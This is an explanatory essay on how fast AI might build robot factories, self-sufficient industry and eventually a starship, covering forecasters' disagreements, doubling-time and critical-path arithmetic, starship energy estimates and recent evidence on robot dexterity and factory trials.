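# Could AI quickly build advanced robots and factories? The steps from today's industry to a starship

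## What is the dispute, and what would count as fast?

Forecasters of artificial intelligence (AI) disagree about what machines much smarter than people could do in the physical economy, and how soon. Some believe such an AI could turn today's factories, mines and power stations into an industry of robots that build more robots, which would grow many times over within years. Skeptics expect the same growth to take decades, or doubt it would happen at all. The debate usually extends beyond robots to technology that no existing industry could build. The standard example is a starship, a craft that could travel to another star.

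Well-informed people can disagree by decades about when AI could do without humans altogether. In 2026 the magazine Asterisk published *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, a conversation between Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, and Timothy B. Lee, a journalist who has long written about self-driving cars and delivery robots. Cotra thinks it more likely than not that AI will reach that point within 10 years. Lee gives it less than a 10% chance within 20 years. His median estimate is 50 years, with a 10 to 20% chance that it never happens.

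Cotra calls this milestone self-sufficient AI. In January 2026, in her newsletter Planned Obsolescence, she defined it with a thought experiment in which every human dies and the AI systems, together with the chips, power plants, mines and robots they run, keep making copies of themselves indefinitely. The machines would have to replace whatever wore out, dig up quartz and refine it into silicon, etch the silicon into chips, build and power the data centers that house them, and find substitutes when a material ran short. Whether AI meets the definition also depends on what people choose to hand over. An AI could have all these skills and still not be self-sufficient if humans kept the maintenance of power stations for themselves. Cotra doubts that such a gap would last more than a couple of years, since AI companies and their suppliers would hurry to automate. She thinks self-sufficient AI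 is possible within five years.

Lee's doubts come from watching good machines spread slowly. Six years before the interview, he visited a university campus where small wheeled robots delivered lunch. They worked, and he wrote that they seemed about to appear everywhere. The company behind them is now much larger, but the robots are still not everywhere. Lee cannot say exactly why, though he suspects the cost of repairs and human helpers, and low profits. Lunch delivery is weak evidence for a forecast about the whole economy, and the interviewer, Clara Collier, pointed out that the owner of a chip factory has far more to gain from automation than a sandwich business has. Lee's other example, the driverless-taxi company Waymo, is stronger evidence. Its technology basically works and it has a large market waiting, but he still expects it to need years to build its fleet and win approval from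 regulators.

He does think, though, that an AI could in principle run a society a decade or more before robots could replace people, by having humans wear cameras and earpieces and do whatever physical work it told them to do. He and Cotra would watch much the same evidence over the next few years, above all how many humanoid robots companies make and how capable those robots are. Lee would also look at what the robots cost and how easy they are to repair.

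### The believer's argument in two parts

People who expect fast progress predict more than self-sufficiency. Epoch AI's *The missing half of AI futurism debates* (2026) quotes Cotra's prediction that a civilisation of superhuman AI agents would probably develop near-light-speed spacecraft or molecular nanotechnology (machinery that builds things molecule by molecule) "a year or two into this process". Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI, finds two separate arguments behind forecasts of this kind. The first is that once AI does all the work of AI research, the systems improve so fast that they soon leave human experts far behind. The second is that with enough of these AI workers, radical technologies follow in a couple of years. The second argument holds only if a shortage of brilliant workers is the main obstacle to such technologies.

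Epoch AI has done and read empirical work on the argument about ability, and finds it quite plausible. It thinks hardly anyone has examined how hard particular technologies would be to develop, and it calls for estimates for each technology that start from explicit assumptions about the AI.

The dispute over physical industry begins once one accepts the argument about ability. That argument is easier to accept than it used to be, because AI systems in December 2026 can prove mathematical conjectures that had been open for decades, and they write most of the code at the companies that build them. They are still poor at some more ordinary work. *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (Binder, 2026) compared an AI agent running a small shop to a child running a lemonade stand.

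Lee accepts much of this. As Cotra reminded him, he had written on Twitter that he would not be surprised if AI had the mental abilities for self-sufficiency within 10 years, but that it would not have enough bodies. So the gap between a forecast of 10 years and one of 50 comes mostly from disagreements other than when AI could have those mental abilities. One of them, Cotra said, is how quickly systems far more intelligent than the best humans could discover radically new technology.

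### Doubling times

Believers expect what they call an industrial explosion, in which physical production grows rapidly because machines build more machines. MacAskill and Moorhouse, in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), explain why this has not happened yet. Machines have always needed people to work with them, so a country that keeps adding machines eventually runs out of workers to use them. If robots could do nearly all skilled work, factories could build the additional workers they needed.

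The natural measure of such growth is the doubling time, the time a quantity takes to double. If a quantity starts at N₀ and doubles every T years, it reaches N after

t = T × log₂(N/N₀)

years, where log₂(N/N₀) is the number of doublings between the two. Take humanoid robots. Manufacturers made about 16,000 of them in 2025, according to Denain and Rivière (2026), in *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?*. One billion a year would be 62,500 times as many, and log₂(62,500) is 15.9, or about 16 doublings. At one year per doubling, that takes 16 years. At six months per doubling, the pace of the past few years from a tiny base, it takes 8.

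An error in the starting figure changes this estimate only slightly. If the true number for 2025 were 32,000, production would need one fewer doubling. The doubling time matters more because the wait is proportional to it, so two years per doubling would mean a wait of 32 years. The size of the target matters too. Cotra thinks an AI civilisation of reasonable size would need millions of bodies, and production of ten million robots a year is only about nine doublings away. With yearly doublings, production would reach that level within her ten years, but it would take longer to reach a billion a year.

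The formula also assumes that T stays constant, and much of the dispute is about whether it would. A skeptic can say that early doublings are easy and later ones are slowed by shortages of parts, sites and trained people. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect doublings to speed up instead, because twice as many factories make twice as many AIs and robots, and output more than doubles if the larger population of AIs finds any way to work more efficiently. Suppose the first five doublings of robot production took six months each and the other eleven took two years each. Reaching a billion robots a year would then take about 24.5 years, although extrapolating from the first two and a half years would have predicted eight.

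Doubling time can also describe the growth of whole economies. An economy that grows 3% a year doubles in about 23 years. At 30% a year, a threshold that often comes up in arguments about AI and explosive growth, it doubles in 2.6 years. Binder, a researcher at the grant-maker Coefficient Giving, calculates that a fully automated economy could double its physical output roughly every year. The AI researcher Paul Christiano calls a takeoff "slow" if world output doubles over some four-year interval before it first doubles within a single year, even though the world economy has never come near doubling in four years. In the dispute over industry, a reasonable bar for "fast" is a doubling time of a year or two that lasts through many doublings.

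How fast industry grows is a separate question from when that growth starts. Lee thinks it would take 10 to 20 years to get from a working prototype with all the abilities of a human body to 100 million or a billion cheap, repairable robots. Starting from a first batch of a thousand, that is 17 to 20 doublings, one every 6 to 14 months. Someone who expects fast growth could accept that pace. Most of Lee's 50 years must therefore pass before the prototype exists, or go on the many other things a self-sufficient AI would need. Cotra made a similar point when she told him that they disagreed about whether today's humanoids count, and so about whether a trend has begun. Binder writes that nobody knows whether AI able to do all human cognitive work will arrive in 2030 or 2050, and his annual doubling describes what would happen afterwards.

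Robin Hanson, an economist, and Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI theorist, argued about growth rates in 2008 blog posts later collected in *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013). Hanson extrapolated from the arrival of humans, farming and industry to an economy that would double about once a month after the next change of that size. Yudkowsky saw no reason why an AI that rewrote its own code and had molecular factories should be limited even to that rate, since a factory that builds from atoms can make its own spare parts and solar cells and has little need of suppliers. Hanson replied on his blog, Overcoming Bias, that futurists habitually imagine too much independence, when the most capable producers draw on a worldwide division of labour. He objected far more to the assumption of self-reliance than to the speed. In 2023, Carl Shulman argued for fast growth on the Dwarkesh Podcast without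 relying on molecular machinery. He began with the car industry, which makes more than 60 million vehicles a year, and supposed that AI would convert it to making robots, with untrained people doing the handwork under instruction through a headset. He estimated that the computers, robots and factories would take less than a year to produce an equal quantity of themselves, and that this time would fall to some months. He gave this estimate in conversation, using rough prices and wages. Later work has been more careful. MacAskill and Moorhouse set out the argument in a 2025 research paper. In 2026, Denain and Rivière counted the factories and components that robot makers would need, and Binder based his growth rate on US government statistics on what each industry buys from every other.

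### Four claims that people run together

"AI will transform industry within years" can mean that factories will make enormous numbers of robots, that industry will run without people, that such an industry will grow quickly, or that AI will invent technology far beyond today's. The evidence for these claims differs in kind and quality, and a good case for one can fail to support the others.

The number of robots is the easiest thing to forecast. Denain and Rivière estimate how many might exist, assuming that ordinary human engineers, managers and factory workers run the expansion and mostly setting aside the possibility of robots building robots. Their results don't show whether factories could run without people. Lee describes a future in which specialised robots do 95 to 99% of a job and a person does the rest, so the number of robots grows while people are still needed.

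Cotra's definition of self-sufficient AI requires that industry run without people, but it does not specify how fast industry must grow. A machine economy that took thirty years to copy itself would meet the definition, but its growth would not be explosive. Growth can also be fast while people still do some of the work. In Shulman's account, people build the first wave of robots, and Binder estimates that if people still had to do one task in twenty, production could grow twentyfold before it ran short of workers.

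Binder's annual doubling is about growth alone. He uses American production methods from 2017 and assumes no research, so AI doesn't need to be brilliant, but it must be able to do ordinary human work at a competitive cost. The calculation also assumes full automation, which he argues for separately. A skeptic can reject that argument and still accept every figure in the tables.

MacAskill and Moorhouse treat invention separately. They define a "technology explosion" as a large and sustained rise in the rate of technological progress, perhaps enough to fit a century of progress into a decade. They expect it to come first and to supply the better robots that set industry growing. Binder puts growth with existing methods first and new technology after a few doublings. Cotra considers a route in which invention could make the robot workforce unnecessary. AI systems in a data centre would direct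 people and robots in biology laboratories until they developed microscopic machines that copy themselves. She finds it hard to give this a very low probability.

The distinction is decisive for a starship, because doubling today's output sixteen times would produce about 65,000 times as many lorries, turbines and computer chips, but no engine that could reach another star. Even with a correct design for the engine, someone would first have to make the materials, machine tools and test stands needed to build and test it.

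## What steps lie between today's industry and a starship?

The path from today's industry to a starship is a dependency chain, a series of steps in which each tool, material or factory has to exist before the next one can. The table shows one possible chain of seven steps. Industry might not follow exactly this route, and the two sides disagree about how many steps could overlap or be skipped.

| Step | What it needs first | State today | Wait or overlap? |
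|---|---|---|---|
| AI directs hired people | Capable AI, existing computers, money | The parts exist, but nobody runs a large industry this way | Can begin at once |
| Converted factories make robots | Money, designs, trained staff | Begun on a small scale | Overlaps with AI-directed work |
| Robots make robots | A first generation of capable robots | Does not exist | Waits for those robots, then arrives task by task |
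| Automated mines, power and chip plants | Robots that can work outside a robot factory | Partly automated, with people still essential | Overlaps with robot-making |
| Better machine tools and materials | Today's tools, laboratories and test equipment | Improving gradually | Design can start early, but production waits for tests |
| Industry in space | Rockets, compact refineries, remote operators or robots | Rockets exist, the industry does not | Can start small before the earlier steps finish |
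| The starship | An engine or launcher, new materials, test sites | Does not exist | Design can start early, but building waits |

### From hired people to factories on the Moon

An AI in an ordinary data centre could start by hiring people and directing them through phones, cameras and earpieces. In *Import AI 480*, a newsletter on AI research, Clark describes a thin glove from Meta that records fingertip force and hand position as the wearer handles objects. He imagines an AI paying people to wear such gloves so it could correct their movements as they worked and collect data from them. Robot makers need the same kind of data, so this first step could help robot development long before robots replaced anyone.

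*My Takeaways From AI 2027*, an Astral Codex Ten blog post by a contributor to that scenario of very fast AI progress, describes superintelligent AI obtaining money and then government support before buying existing car factories with human staff. Later, in special economic zones free of the usual regulations, machines could fill a desert with factories. The precedent is Willow Run, the American bomber plant of the Second World War, which was producing a bomber an hour three years after the government asked Ford to build it. The scenario allows superintelligent AI one year for a comparable change. The blogger is skeptical of that, but only because of "vague heuristics". Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the forecasters behind the scenario, expects AI to create a robot economy within months once it turns to robotics, according to *Daniel Kokotajlo on AI 2027*.

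Tesla has started a conversion of this kind. In 2026 it removed its Model S and Model X assembly line in Fremont, California, to make room to build its Optimus humanoid robot. The removal took 46 days, according to Dnistran's *See How Tesla Tore Down The Model S Factory To Build Robots*. Tesla talks of making a million robots a year but has given no firm date. Producing them will probably be harder than clearing the floor. Optimus has about 10,000 unique parts, and Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, expects production to rise slowly at first because the technology is new, according to *马斯克发布大合照* (2026), a report from the Chinese financial news service 财联社.

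An industrial explosion depends on the next step, in which robots make robots. Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion* (2025), a research note that its authors call rough, describes a set of factories in which machines make parts for other machines, until the whole set can reproduce itself. No single robot would need to be able to assemble a copy of itself. People would have to build the first generation.

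Mines, power stations and chip plants appear fourth in the table, but robot makers don't have to wait for automated ones. They can buy steel, electricity and chips from today's human-staffed suppliers. Automated suppliers become necessary only when robot production outgrows the existing ones, or when AI has to manage without people. AI is still far from managing without people. In Cotra and Lee's conversation, Cotra guessed that today's AI systems need tens of millions of people to keep them running. She forecasts self-sufficient AI within ten years, assuming that companies will automate physical and software work at the same time.

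Better machine tools and materials depend less strictly on the earlier steps. An AI could design a new alloy at any time, but someone still has to melt it, load it until it breaks and try again. Forethought expects progress in some technologies to speed up only after industry has grown, because the experiments need physical equipment.

Space industry is far from present practice, but researchers have already planned it in some detail. *Affordable, Rapid Bootstrapping of the Space Industry and Solar System Civilization* (Metzger, Muscatello and colleagues, 2016) models a lunar industry that starts with as little as 12 tonnes of landed equipment and becomes self-sustaining in about 20 years. At first the industry would be far from able to copy itself, but its closure, the share of its own parts, materials and energy that it makes, would rise over six generations of equipment. In Clark's summary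 of the plan, the first generation would make gases, water, crude alloys, ceramics and solar cells, with plastics and rubber to follow. The robots' cameras, computers and motors would come from Earth until they could be made on the Moon, and only the last generation would make all its electronics locally.

If Earth sends 12 tonnes, the industry grows to 156 tonnes, with 60 humanoid robots. With 41 tonnes from Earth and faster manufacturing, it could reach 40,000 tonnes and 100,000 robots. Clark estimates that delivery would cost between $1.5 billion and $4.2 billion on SpaceX's Starship, a rocket for reaching orbit and the Moon, not other stars. By the end, the plan needs robot software only as capable as a mouse, and Clark thinks AI is already well beyond that.

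People on Earth would operate the first machines remotely, so this step could begin before robots can run factories alone. But the 20-year estimate comes from what Metzger and colleagues call simple modelling, and nobody has yet run such a workshop on the Moon. *Space Development and Space Science Together, an Historic Opportunity* (2016) also finds that a self-supporting space industry is feasible, and estimates that establishing one would take several decades.

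### The critical path

Project planners call the longest run of steps that must follow one another the critical path. A step that takes d years ends at

end time = d + (the latest end time among the steps it needs)

and the project ends when its last step does.

Suppose a robot factory takes one year to build. It needs metal from a mine that takes four years to open and chips from a plant that takes three years to build. The three projects would take eight years if done one after another. If they all start on the same day, the factory can begin work after four years, when the mine opens. Building the chip plant twice as fast would then save no time. Opening the mine in two years instead of four would save only one year, because the factory would still have to wait for the chip plant. A very intelligent AI could therefore speed up most of a project and hardly change its end date.

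Suppliers of unfamiliar parts will probably determine how soon the first few million robots can be built, since the buildings, steel and electricity already exist. The timing of a starship probably depends more on experiments, because engineers need a material before they can build an engine from it, and they need to fire the engine before they know whether to build a ship around it.

### Forethought's three stages

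Forethought divides an industrial explosion into three stages according to what does the physical work. AI-directed human labour comes first because it requires better thinking from AI but no new machines. Forethought estimates that this stage could raise physical output about tenfold. Good instructions would make workers about twice as productive, good management would make firms about three times as productive, and the number of manual workers would double as people left desk jobs that AI had taken over. Together these factors give a twelvefold increase, which Forethought rounds to ten. The figure looks generous because it assumes that equipment and materials increase to match, and a factory that doubled its workers without adding presses would not stamp twice as many parts.

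There is a limit to how efficiently people can work, so demand for more physical labour would then lead to investment in robots. This would begin the second stage, autonomous robot factories, in which growth could drive further growth. Eventually these factories would reach a limit on how fast anyone can build large objects. Small objects are quicker to build, much as bacteria multiply faster than larger organisms, so designers would have a reason to keep shrinking the machines. The last stage is nanotechnology, if it is feasible.

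In Forethought's scheme, AI-directed human labour corresponds to the hired people and the first converted factories in the seven-step chain. Autonomous robot factories correspond to robot-made robots and the automation of their suppliers, while nanotechnology is an extreme case of better tools. The scheme has no separate stage for space industry or starships, and its order is not fixed. Forethought allows that AI might develop advanced nanotechnology before any industrial explosion, in which case growth could be faster from the start.

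### The energy in a starship

Take a ship of 1,000 tonnes, or 10⁶ kilograms, travelling at a tenth of the speed of light, which is 3 × 10⁷ metres per second. Its kinetic energy is

½mv² = ½ × 10⁶ × (3 × 10⁷)² = 4.5 × 10²⁰ joules.

Relativity adds less than 1% to the ship's kinetic energy. The world uses 18 to 20 terawatts, or 5.7 to 6.3 × 10²⁰ joules a year, so the ship's kinetic energy equals roughly three quarters of a year of world energy use.

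That is a minimum, since it leaves out losses at launch and the fuel for stopping. In *A Self-Reproducing Interstellar Probe*, Freitas (1980) designed a ship with the same 1,000-tonne payload and a slightly higher speed, 12% of the speed of light. He based it on Daedalus, a British Interplanetary Society design for a fusion-powered probe that would fly past a nearby star. Freitas's ship had to stop, so it needed fuel for braking and much more fuel to get the braking fuel up to speed. Fully fuelled, it would weigh 10.7 million tonnes, about 10.1 million of them fusion fuel. Fusion turns roughly 0.4% of the fuel's mass into energy, so the fuel would hold about 3.5 × 10²⁴ joules, more than the world would use in 5,000 years at today's rate.

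The payload included a 443-tonne "seed", which would land on a moon of a giant planet in another star system. Over 500 years, robots for mining, refining, assembly and repair would enlarge it into a factory of 346,000 tonnes. The factory would then take another 500 years to build one new ship, while balloon-borne plants extracted fuel from the planet's atmosphere. Freitas calculated that the seed would need 390,000 years if it skipped the growth stage and built the ship with only the machines it had brought.

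The need to produce computers nearly made Freitas's design unworkable. At the production rates he assumed, the robots needed to make them would have weighed more than the whole seed. He solved this by having some robots spend 267 years making more of themselves before switching to electronics. Metzger and colleagues, working with much newer technology, also left complete local production of electronics until last.

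*Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* (Freitas and Merkle, 2004) gives the seed's doubling time as 53.7 years, more than twice that of an economy growing at 3% a year. The seed needs between nine and ten doublings to become the full factory. If each doubling took a year, the growth would take about a decade. The 500 years of growth therefore reflect the machinery Freitas chose, most of it only modestly better than what existed in 1980. Nobody had done a detailed design study for a ship of that size, and Freitas wrote that its ultimate feasibility was unknown.

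### Taking Mercury apart

Armstrong and Sandberg (2013), in *Eternity in six hours*, got much shorter times by shrinking the payload and leaving most of the energy supply at home. They worked at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute and were interested in the Fermi paradox, the puzzle of why we see no sign of aliens. The puzzle is harder to solve if a civilisation could easily reach other galaxies.

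Their probe carries a self-copying machine that weighs 30 grams, including its AI and manipulator arms. They defend the figure by analogy with a one-gram acorn, which grows into an oak, and they take about 500 tonnes, the mass of Freitas's seed, as an upper limit. Fixed launchers such as coilguns, which accelerate objects with electromagnets, would get the probe up to speed, so it would need a rocket only to stop.

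Even so, nearly all of the probe is fuel. If a rocket's exhaust leaves at speed u and the ship has to shed speed v, then

starting mass / final mass = exp[(c/u) × artanh(v/c)]

where c is the speed of light. Armstrong and Sandberg give a fission rocket an exhaust speed of about 4% of c. To stop from half the speed of light, it must start about a million times heavier than it finishes, so they allow 35 tonnes of probe for 30 grams of cargo. Their fusion probe weighs 15 tonnes and travels at 80% of the speed of light. A probe that brakes with antimatter weighs 5 kilograms and travels at 99%.

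The launchers would run on a Dyson swarm, a vast number of separate solar collectors orbiting the Sun, built with material from Mercury. Armstrong and Sandberg start with one square kilometre of solar panels on the planet's surface and assume that a third of the collected sunlight becomes useful power. A tenth of that power throws rock into space. Half of the rock is suitable for collectors, and turning it into collectors in the right orbits takes five years. The new collectors send power back to Mercury to launch more rock. On these assumptions the planet is gone in 31 years and 85 days, with most of its mass leaving in the last four years.

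In their calculation, the five years of processing slow the project far more than any shortage of energy does. At Mercury's distance from the Sun, each square metre of collector would supply about 3,000 watts of useful power, and a tenth of that could lift the rock for another square metre in under three days. Over the whole 31 years, power would double about 55 times, or once every seven months on average. The calculation has no separate term for the time and material needed to build the mines, launchers and refineries, so it is a far better test of the energy supply than of the industry.

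With the swarm complete, sending two fusion probes to each of about 760 million galaxies would take six hours of the Sun's output, which is the six hours in the paper's title. The result depends heavily on the cargo weighing only 30 grams. With a 500-tonne machine as cargo, the same launch would take 11,400 years of the Sun's output. Armstrong and Sandberg regard rocket efficiency and the amount of dust between galaxies as the weakest parts of the design.

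The 31 years also begin late in the sequence of steps, when an automated mine is already working on Mercury. Armstrong and Sandberg assume that people will develop AI and self-copying machines in the next few millennia, but they don't estimate when. Their work is good evidence that known physics permits the project and that growth could make it quick once the machines exist, but it provides very little evidence about how soon anyone could invent them. Epoch AI calls the paper a striking example of working out a route to a future technology.

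### Forty-four doublings to the Sun's full output

The Sun gives off 3.8 × 10²⁶ watts. Starting from 19 terawatts, the number of doublings needed to match it is

log₂(3.8 × 10²⁶ / 1.9 × 10¹³) ≈ 44.

Starting from 18 or 20 terawatts instead would change the number of doublings by less than 0.1. If energy use doubled every year, which would be extraordinarily fast, it would reach the Sun's full output in 44 years.

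Only the first part of that growth would fit on Earth. Forethought estimates that the planet receives 2 × 10¹⁷ watts of sunlight, about 13 doublings above present energy use. If industry could use only 5% of that sunlight, the share Forethought assumes for running robots, energy use could double 9 times. An economy that runs on sunlight would need space for the other 31 to 35 doublings, so it could not skip the space-industry step.

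A single starship needs far less energy. After ten doublings, the world would use as much energy in six or seven hours as the 1,000-tonne ship would have at a tenth of light speed. A fast-growing industry would have plenty of energy for one ship well before it had a swarm around the Sun. It would still need a way to transfer that energy to the ship without destroying it, and a way to stop the ship at its destination.

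### How each side reads the chain

A skeptic would say that progress could stall at any of the seven steps. The delays add up, and getting through all seven is less likely than getting through any one. If each step has an 80% chance of working within some period, given that the earlier ones have worked, the chance for the whole chain is 0.8⁷, or about 21%. At 60% a step, it falls to about 3%.

Believers reply that most steps can be done in more than one way. Armstrong and Sandberg call their plan "a conjunction of designs", meaning that every part has to work, but they point out that most of the requirements have alternatives. If engineers could not make a probe slim enough to avoid dust, for instance, they might shield it. *Autonomous AI-Cosmoindustry and the Quiet Expansion Filter* (2026) argues that interstellar probes could manage with partial copying, local repairs, scavenged material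 and spare modules instead of copying themselves perfectly. Such probes could also be much smaller than a crewed ship, so an interstellar craft need not weigh anything like 1,000 tonnes.

If each step has two independent routes, each with a 60% chance of working, the chance that at least one works is 84%, and the chance of completing all seven steps rises from 3% to about 30%. Success at one step can also make the next more likely. For example, robots good enough to build other robots could probably do much of the work in a power station. If the first step had an 80% chance and each of the other six had a 95% chance once the one before it had worked, the chance of completing all seven would be 59%. These percentages are illustrative, but they show how people who agree about each machine can still disagree widely about the starship.

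The second routes help only if they are independent, and some are not. Robots with poor hands would hold back robot assembly, mining and chip-making together, and switching from one kind of mine to another would not help if both needed the same robots. People directed by AI are a real alternative for these early steps, as long as enough are willing. Today's mines and factories are another, because they can supply the first robots while automation catches up. For the steps up to robot-made robots, then, the believer's reading seems better to me, provided that AI can control a robot well enough to do the work.

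The skeptic's reading is stronger for the later steps. AI-directed labour and factory conversion rest on known engineering. So do mines, power stations and chip plants, though it is uncertain whether machines could run them without people. Industry on the Moon would use mostly familiar chemistry in equipment that has never worked there. The starship relies on known physics, but nobody has built a fusion engine, a coilgun that can launch something at half the speed of light or a 30-gram machine that can build a factory from an asteroid. Industry also has no human-run versions of these to use while engineers develop better ones. Cotra's route through microscopic self-copying machines might skip the robot factories, but those machines would still have to make an engine, and someone would have to test it.

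Some tests would take decades. At a tenth of the speed of light, a ship takes about 42 years to reach the nearest star, and a signal takes another four to come back. Engineers would have to wait about 46 years to learn whether their first ship had stopped safely, if they wanted to know that before building a second.

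## Can robots do the physical work if the AI controlling them is good enough?

The early steps of the chain depend on robots that can handle parts and tools nearly as well as people. Humanoid robots are already on sale, but few do useful work. More than 60% of those shipped in the first half of 2026 were for entertainment, data collection or research, according to figures from the firm Counterpoint in Hindustan Times' *Humanoid robots are coming*. Cotra and Lee disagree about why. Cotra asked whether the robots have "bad bodies" or "bad brains", and leans towards brains. If she is right, a much smarter AI could improve existing robots with new software. If the bodies are the problem, someone first has to design, test and manufacture better motors, sensors and batteries.

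### The case for control

If a person can do a job by operating a robot, then the robot's body is good enough and only the control is missing. Binder points out that people have worked this way since the late 1940s, when they began using remote manipulators to handle radioactive material. Operators have since used machines to build underwater structures and perform surgery. Industrial arms have been stronger and more precise than human arms for over half a century, but they could not see or think, so engineers had to program every motion in advance, at great expense.

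Binder doesn't think robots need excellent hands either. Amputees farm and weld with split hooks, which have two rigid fingers worked by a cable and no sense of touch. Robots with ordinary cameras and simple grippers can now fold laundry and assemble cardboard boxes. In a factory without human workers, engineers could also mount a tool directly on a robot's arm, so the robot wouldn't need to grip it.

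Some of the evidence for this view comes from Lee's own newsletter, Understanding AI. *Why humanoid robots won't catch up to human workers any time soon* (2026) discusses the Tesla robots that served drinks at a company event in 2024. Their hardware was good enough for the job but their software was not, so Tesla apparently had people control them remotely.

These examples show that the machines can do skilled work, but not that they can do it cheaply. Companies used remote manipulators where people could not safely go, so they accepted slow work and costly equipment. An amputee with a hook still has a human shoulder and often a second hand. The test can also understate what a robot's body can do, because today's operators feel very little of what the robot touches. An AI connected directly to the motors might do better.

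A cleaner comparison changes only the AI. In November 2026, Artificial Analysis, a firm that tests AI models, had nine language models direct the same simulated robot, a Unitree G1 humanoid with 29 joints, three-fingered hands and a camera in its head. Each model wrote code to direct the robot while a separate controller kept it balanced. The models practiced each of ten household and industrial tasks five times, then attempted them in rooms with new layouts and lighting. Scores ranged from 29 to 71 out of 100, including partial credit, according to Laurente-Ticong's *OpenAI Leads a Humanoid Robot Benchmark*. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra came first and completed 61 of its 100 attempts.

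The best AI scored more than twice as much as the worst with the same robot body, but all nine were poor at grasping. They all got full marks for walking through a warehouse without moving the packages, but none put any laundry into the washing machine, and they placed five dishes in 90 attempts at loading a dishwasher. Whenever a model got a box onto a shelf, the robot had squeezed the box between its palms without closing its fingers. If a person operated the same simulated hands, it would be easier to tell whether the fingers or the AI caused the failures.

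A smaller experiment on real robot arms, by a group called Robocurve, supports Cotra more directly. Astra had to stand three bottles upright, and at first it succeeded in 5 of 10 attempts. The researchers then gave it software that let it adjust the arms' speed and send several commands at once. With the same arms and AI model, it succeeded in all 10. The median time fell from 16.6 minutes to 4, and the average cost of AI processing fell from $164 to $13 per attempt. At that rate, the processing still costs roughly $190 an hour, about six times the $30 hourly wage in Binder's calculations.

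General AI models are not yet dexterous. An earlier version of OpenAI's Astra briefly led RoboDojo, a set of 42 simulated tasks. According to Understanding Robots' *Why testing robot models is even harder than testing LLMs*, this was mainly because it excelled at tasks that need knowledge, such as arranging number tiles to form the largest possible number. It struggled with precise movements, which the best specialised robot models handled better. Astra also pauses for seconds at a time to think about its next movement, according to Understanding Robots' *OpenAI’s Astra model is shockingly good at robotics*. Some roboticists still expect general models to replace specialised ones, while others think general models will remain too slow to react.

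### Touch

The best-known case against today's robot bodies is *Why Today's Humanoids Won't Learn Dexterity*, by the roboticist Rodney Brooks. A human hand has about 17,000 touch receptors, including about 1,000 in each fingertip. Brooks describes two videos from a Swedish laboratory in which a woman takes a match from a box and lights it. She needs seven seconds in the first video. In the second, her fingertips are anaesthetised, and she fumbles, drops matches and takes four times as long.

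Brooks's argument is mostly about training data. AI learned to recognise speech and label images from huge collections of recordings and pictures, and engineers already knew how to record sound and images while preserving the important information. Nobody has an equivalent method for recording, storing and playing back touch. Companies such as Tesla and Figure have tried to train humanoids on videos of people working, but a video does not record how hard a hand is pressing. Brooks concludes that these robots will not become dexterous, and that the first profitable use of humanoids with even minimal dexterity is more than ten years away. He has a commercial interest in the question, since his company makes wheeled warehouse robots.

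The woman with numb fingertips still lit the match. Her brain made up for much of the missing touch by working more slowly, although she could feel forces in the rest of her hand and arm, which gave her an advantage over most robots. Robots have since managed something similar. In September 2025 Benjie Holson, a colleague of Brooks, published 15 household challenges for humanoids, which Brooks cited as examples of the dexterity that robots lacked. The company Physical Intelligence completed 11 of them within months, according to Scientific American's *He built the ultimate test for humanoid robots, and they beat it*.

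One robot spread peanut butter and turned a key in a lock without force sensors. A camera near the fingers shows how the rubber and the object deform, and the AI uses this to estimate the force. Holson had expected both tasks to need force sensing. He used to think home robots were at least 15 years away, and now says at least six years.

This result seriously weakens the claim that robots need a human sense of touch, but the robot is far from ready for a job. *Where Autonomy Works* (Rivière and Denain, 2026) reports that it succeeded about 52% of the time across these challenges. It took about five times as long as a person to use the key, and it had probably trained on the same locks. Holson warns that it might fail with a different table, lighting or sock.

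Brooks also says that nobody has built jointed fingers with the strength and working life that industry needs, and this claim has held up better than his first. *15 Reasons Robotics is Hard*, from the newsletter Second Thoughts, reports that some companies have packed thousands of sensors into a robotic fingertip, but that none of these sensors can withstand heavy use.

Human-like hands are also harder to control. Google DeepMind published results for its Gemini Robotics 2 model in July 2026, and Humanoid.guide's *Google DeepMind demonstrates Gemini Robotics 2 humanoid control* lists them by task. A robot with human-like hands succeeded 92% of the time at unscrewing a light bulb, 36% of the time at screwing one in, and 40% of the time at a ziplock task. Robots with two-fingered grippers succeeded 74% of the time at general picking and placing, which is easier work.

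Poor hands may not matter much if the rest of the robot is good. Lee told Cotra that cheap, reliable humanoids with bad hands could probably do most tasks, though people might have to redesign the world's machines with bigger knobs. His view is close to Binder's on this point. He worries much more about how long the robots would last than about their hands.

### Factory trials in 2026

Humanoids in factories today mostly pick things up and put them in the right place. In November 2026 Google DeepMind announced a newer model, Gemini Robotics 2.5, and a trial at two Mercedes-Benz plants in Hungary and Germany. Apptronik's humanoid, Apollo 2, took metal brackets from bins of loose parts and laid them in trays in the order each vehicle needed. It succeeded 96% of the time, according to Infobae's *Google prueba robot humanoide en fábricas de Mercedes-Benz y publica una prueba* (2026). One failure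 in 25 would be too many for most production lines, and Google DeepMind describes the result as a pilot test.

The Chinese company Xiaomi reported that its humanoid robot fed nuts to a machine on a car production line with 90.2% success in March 2026 and 98% by July. People succeed about 99% of the time. According to Chip.pl's *Robot awansował z praktykanta. Tylko jeden punkt dzieli robota Xiaomi od człowieka* (2026), an eight-hour shift has about 379 cycles of 76 seconds each, so the robot would fail nearly eight times per shift and a person fewer than four.

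Even a 98% success rate would save a lot of labour. The robot would fail about once an hour, and if a worker took two minutes to fix each failure, one worker could look after roughly 30 robots. But the factory would still need that worker, as Lee expects. Errors also accumulate in longer jobs. A robot that gets each step right 98% of the time, and cannot correct its mistakes, would complete a 50-step assembly only 36% of the time (0.98⁵⁰). At 99.99% a step, it would succeed 99.5% of the time.

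Robots have reached success rates of 99% or more on some simple tasks. The Shanghai company AgiBot ran a group of robots for more than 64 hours over six days in a Nanchang factory, where they inspected and moved products. They completed over 60,000 tasks with 99.99% success, or about six failures, according to the news site Lebanon24's *روبوتات صينية تنفّذ عشرات آلاف المهام داخل مصنع*. Rivière and Denain describe a robot from DYNA Robotics that folded more than 850 napkins in 24 hours with 99.4% success and no human help, at about 60% of human speed. They also report that the battery maker CATL claims its humanoids plug connectors into battery packs with 99% reliability at human speed. Plugging them in is harder than it sounds because the connectors are on flexible cables, which twist and sag.

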